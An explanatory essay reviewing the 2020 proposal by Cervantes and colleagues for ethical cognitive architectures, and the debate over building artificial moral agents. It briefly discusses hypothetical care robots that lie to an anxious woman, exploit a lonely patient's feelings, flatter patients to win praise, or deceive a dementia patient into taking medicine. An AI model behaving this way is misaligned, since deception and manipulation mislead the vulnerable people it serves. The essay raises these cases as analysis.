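In September 2020, ten months after the survey of existing agents, Cervantes and colleagues, including survey co-authors Salvador Cervantes and Sonia López, considered what a more capable agent would need. They proposed ethical cognitive architectures, which add mechanisms for making explicit ethical judgements to an ordinary cognitive architecture. Their nine-page paper gives two reasons for building such architectures and six challenges that researchers would have to overcome, but presents no new model or experiment.

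### Two reasons to build them

Some researchers build cognitive architectures to model human cognition as a whole. People make ethical decisions, so a model that cannot make them is incomplete. This argument is convincing to anyone who shares that aim, but it only justifies building a model to study, not putting one in charge of a robot. It also leaves open whether ethics needs its own mechanism or whether a good general architecture would need little added.

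Cervantes and colleagues also expected agents that process ethical information to have new uses. Social scientists could fill a simulated institution with corruptible agents to study what causes corruption and how to reduce it. In a simulated licensing office, for instance, they could raise clerks' pay in one run and the risk of getting caught in another, then compare the number of bribes. Writing in the first year of COVID-19, Cervantes and colleagues also suggested simulating how people behave under the strict rules that governments impose in a pandemic.

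Such a simulation needs agents that can recognise a rule and still break it, but it may not need a whole cognitive architecture. J. O. Gutierrez-Garcia and L.-F. Rodríguez, one of Cervantes's earlier co-authors, had already published a paper on corruptible agents in 2016. Researchers would also have to check the simulation's results against the behaviour of real clerks, because those results follow from the assumptions they build into it. Even if the simulated clerks behaved exactly like real ones, that would not show that the same architecture could produce a well-behaved care robot.

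Cervantes and his co-authors were less impressed by some other arguments for artificial moral agents (AMAs). They thought it was a common error to rely on extreme cases, such as the trolley problem or the tunnel problem, in which a self-driving car must hit either a child or the tunnel wall. They cited psychologists who find these dilemmas unrealistic and unlike the moral situations people meet in everyday life. The criticism also applies to their own 2019 survey, which had used a trolley-type case.

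### The dispute over building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) made a broader attack on the usual arguments in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Cervantes and colleagues cited the paper but did not respond to its criticisms.

Machine ethicists often argue that robots will inevitably have to make moral decisions as they move into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, uses a caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. They give a similar reply to the argument that building ethics into machines would prevent harm. Engineers made lifts safer by fitting sensors to the doors, without giving them moral reasoning. If a machine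 is too unpredictable to be safe, its makers can restrict where it operates.

They concluded that none of the usual reasons justified building artificial moral agents. Until machine ethicists found better ones, they called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, though academics could keep studying the question.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they argue that safety is not enough for some other machines. A robot that is merely safe won't pull anyone out of a river, for example. Safety also can't settle which patient a triage robot should treat first, or whether a patient may refuse medicine that would help. Formosa and Ryan would leave such judgements to a machine only where handing them to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

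Much of their case depends on examples of self-driving cars that have to choose whom to hit, the sort of example that Cervantes and colleagues distrust. Their everyday examples are more realistic, but they usually leave time for a person to decide. A robot can generally call a nurse when a man refuses his tablets, for instance. If he falls into a river, there is no time to call anyone, but the robot hardly needs moral reasoning to determine that it should help.

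They could answer that ringing the nurse is itself a moral decision, because it reduces the man's privacy. A robot that rang about every refusal would soon become intolerable. But a designer could write a rule in advance for when it should ring, so the robot needs its own judgement only if refusals vary too much for a rule to cover. They may well vary that much for a robot that lives with someone for years.

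Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reject AMAs on more basic grounds. For Aristotle, people earn moral praise or blame for their voluntary actions, which are those they originate themselves, knowing what the actions involve. A machine can find the best means to a goal, but people set the goal. Sison and Redín therefore class it as an instrument, which can work well but cannot be morally good. They also argue that machines will face the conflicts Formosa and Ryan describe only if people allow it, and that laws could keep a human in charge. As evidence that AMAs are not inevitable, they cite the 2019 survey by Cervantes and his co-authors, which found only early prototypes.

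The Aristotelian argument weakens Cervantes's proposal less than it might appear to, because it depends partly on a soul that Sison and Redín concede is empirically unverifiable. Even if they are right, an explicit ethical agent only has to process ethical information and reach a judgement, and it can do both without deserving praise. Such a machine can still handle a refusal better than one designed only for safety, even if "moral agent" may be a bad name for it. Their point about the law is harder to dismiss, at least for care robots, but keeping a human in charge may be impossible in a car that has to brake within a second.

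### Staying out of the dispute

Cervantes and colleagues declined to join this dispute, but they concluded that ethical mechanisms "are necessary" because of how people and artificial agents already interact.

This takes a side even when read as the conditional claim that artificial agents need ethical mechanisms if people are going to live alongside them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work among people, but deny that the robots therefore need to reason about ethics. The paper would be consistent if "ethical mechanisms" included ordinary safety features, but the paper defines an ethical cognitive architecture by its capacity for explicit ethical judgement.

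The 2019 survey has a similar tension, but one that is easier to resolve. Reiter and colleagues classify it as neutral but also find in it a reason in favour of AMAs, namely that it proposes ethical frameworks for safe interaction between people and AI. Since the survey's definition of an AMA includes agents that merely avoid immoral behaviour, the safe machines that the critics want could arguably meet its requirement for ethical mechanisms.

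The 2020 paper could have remained neutral by giving only its two reasons. A model of human cognition and a simulation of corruption are both research tools, and even the proposed moratorium would still allow research.

### What the agent would need

Three of the challenges concern the agent's own abilities. Cervantes and colleagues first want agents to have moral emotions, because even a coherent set of rules will not prevent moral conflicts in an unpredictable world where people and other machines may not share the agent's values. When choosing an action, such an agent would weigh its anticipated guilt at breaking a norm or pride in respecting it. It would also register guilt or pride afterwards.

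Suppose a care robot considers telling an anxious woman that her son is on his way when he isn't. Anticipated guilt should make it less likely to lie. If it lies anyway and she finds out, guilt afterwards should make it less likely to lie again. This use of guilt builds on the 2016 model, which attached emotional values to keeping and breaking rules.

The two sides disagree about whether this could work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote that emotions were "not even on the horizon" of AI and robotics. Formosa and Ryan think a functional equivalent of guilt could provide the benefits without any feeling, while Sison and Redín find it hard to see how guilt can guide an agent that does not experience it. For the robot in the example, a functional equivalent seems enough. If a stored value reliably stops it from lying, the robot's lack of feeling leaves the woman no worse off. However, choosing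 the right value is still as hard as it was in 2016.

The next challenge is moral agency, which Cervantes and his co-authors define, unusually, as the ability to communicate and negotiate with people and other agents in order to cooperate. They suspect that this would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, for agents with different ethical theories. Even a shared theory may not be enough. Two utilitarian robots could both try to maximise a patient's well-being and still disagree about whether to wake her for her medicine, if one gave more weight to an hour's sleep.

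The 2020 proposal treats empathy as the foundation for cooperation and divides it into separate functions. The agent has to reason about what is in someone else's mind and simulate being in that person's position. It also has to find some consistency among its own competing desires and values, so that it can cooperate without abandoning its principles. For example, a robot deciding whether to wake a patient for her medication would infer that she is exhausted, simulate what being woken would be like for her, and weigh that against the missed dose. These functions don't guarantee kindness, because a robot that can model a lonely patient's feelings could also exploit them.

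The authors introduce autonomy with the example of a washing machine, which moves from one cycle to the next without help but is only automatic. A self-driving car that travels between cities by itself might also be only automatic. True autonomy, as they describe it, requires self-governance. The agent would have norms that govern its decisions, and it could acquire new values or modify existing ones. It would also need a motivational system to drive its behaviour. In people, such a system serves needs that range from food and safety to esteem and self-actualisation. The authors do not specify which needs a robot should have, though the choice could matter a great deal, since a robot that sought esteem might tell patients whatever made them praise it.

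### Trust, standards and liability

A capable agent would be of little use if nobody trusted it. Cervantes and colleagues describe two ways to earn trust. The agent can explain its decisions, or researchers can formally prove that it follows its rules. Explaining decisions addresses the common complaint that modern AI is a "black box". The same complaint prompted a later paper on this type of system, Bickley and Torgler's *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* (2022).

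Formal proof is hard to reconcile with the proposal's idea of autonomy. Researchers might prove that a care robot never gives medicine to a patient who has refused it, but if the robot could later modify its values, the proof would no longer hold unless the designers had prevented it from changing that rule. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see a related inconsistency when supporters of AMAs say both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them. An ethical robot may even be less trustworthy in some respects, as in Formosa and Ryan's example of a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine.

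Standards could provide another basis for trust. Cervantes and colleagues regarded every software standard as implicitly ethical, but they wanted explicitly ethical standards for developing and testing artificial moral agents (AMAs). They listed eleven from IEEE, an international engineering association, numbered P7000 to P7010. Most of these were still drafts in 2020.

IEEE has since published several of them. The standard on fail-safe design came out in 2024, according to a forum post by mu, who had attended some of the working group's meetings. By January 2026, AI Standards Hub listed the standards on data privacy and algorithmic bias as published. IEEE's Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee lists a newer standard on emulated empathy, 7014-2024, and unfinished projects on ethics oversight within organisations.

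Judging by the descriptions in the 2020 paper, none of the original eleven standards would test whether an agent makes good moral judgements. P7000 guides engineers through ethical concerns during design, P7001 sets testable levels of transparency, and P7007 provides shared concepts and definitions for ethically driven robots. A hospital robot could comply with all eleven and still handle refusals badly.

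The remaining challenge is legal responsibility. Cervantes and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that causes an accident while carrying its owner as a passenger. The law could hold the owner, the developer or the seller responsible. The researchers leave the question open, but mention proposals for a mandatory ethics setting or one that people choose themselves. A personal setting would presumably shift some of the blame to the owner, for example if the car injured a pedestrian after the owner had told it to protect its passengers whatever the harm to others.

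Sison and Redín consider a similar case, in which someone ignores the manufacturer's advice and takes the back seat on a busy highway. They hold that person responsible for a crash because it resulted from a voluntary and imprudent choice, even though nobody wanted it. If the person had stayed in the driver's seat, the designers might be at fault instead. This makes sense for a car that needs supervision. But in a car built to carry only passengers, sitting in the back is not imprudent, so the owner in Cervantes's example would have done nothing wrong and the blame would probably fall on the company.

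In 2025 Reiter and colleagues still found no clear rules on liability for AMAs' decisions in the EU AI Act or in US policy proposals. Formosa and Ryan think regulation could fill the gap, either by making manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility or by requiring everyone who uses self-driving cars to pay a tax or buy insurance. Compulsory insurance could compensate an injured pedestrian even if nobody was clearly at fault, but it would not satisfy people who want to see someone punished.
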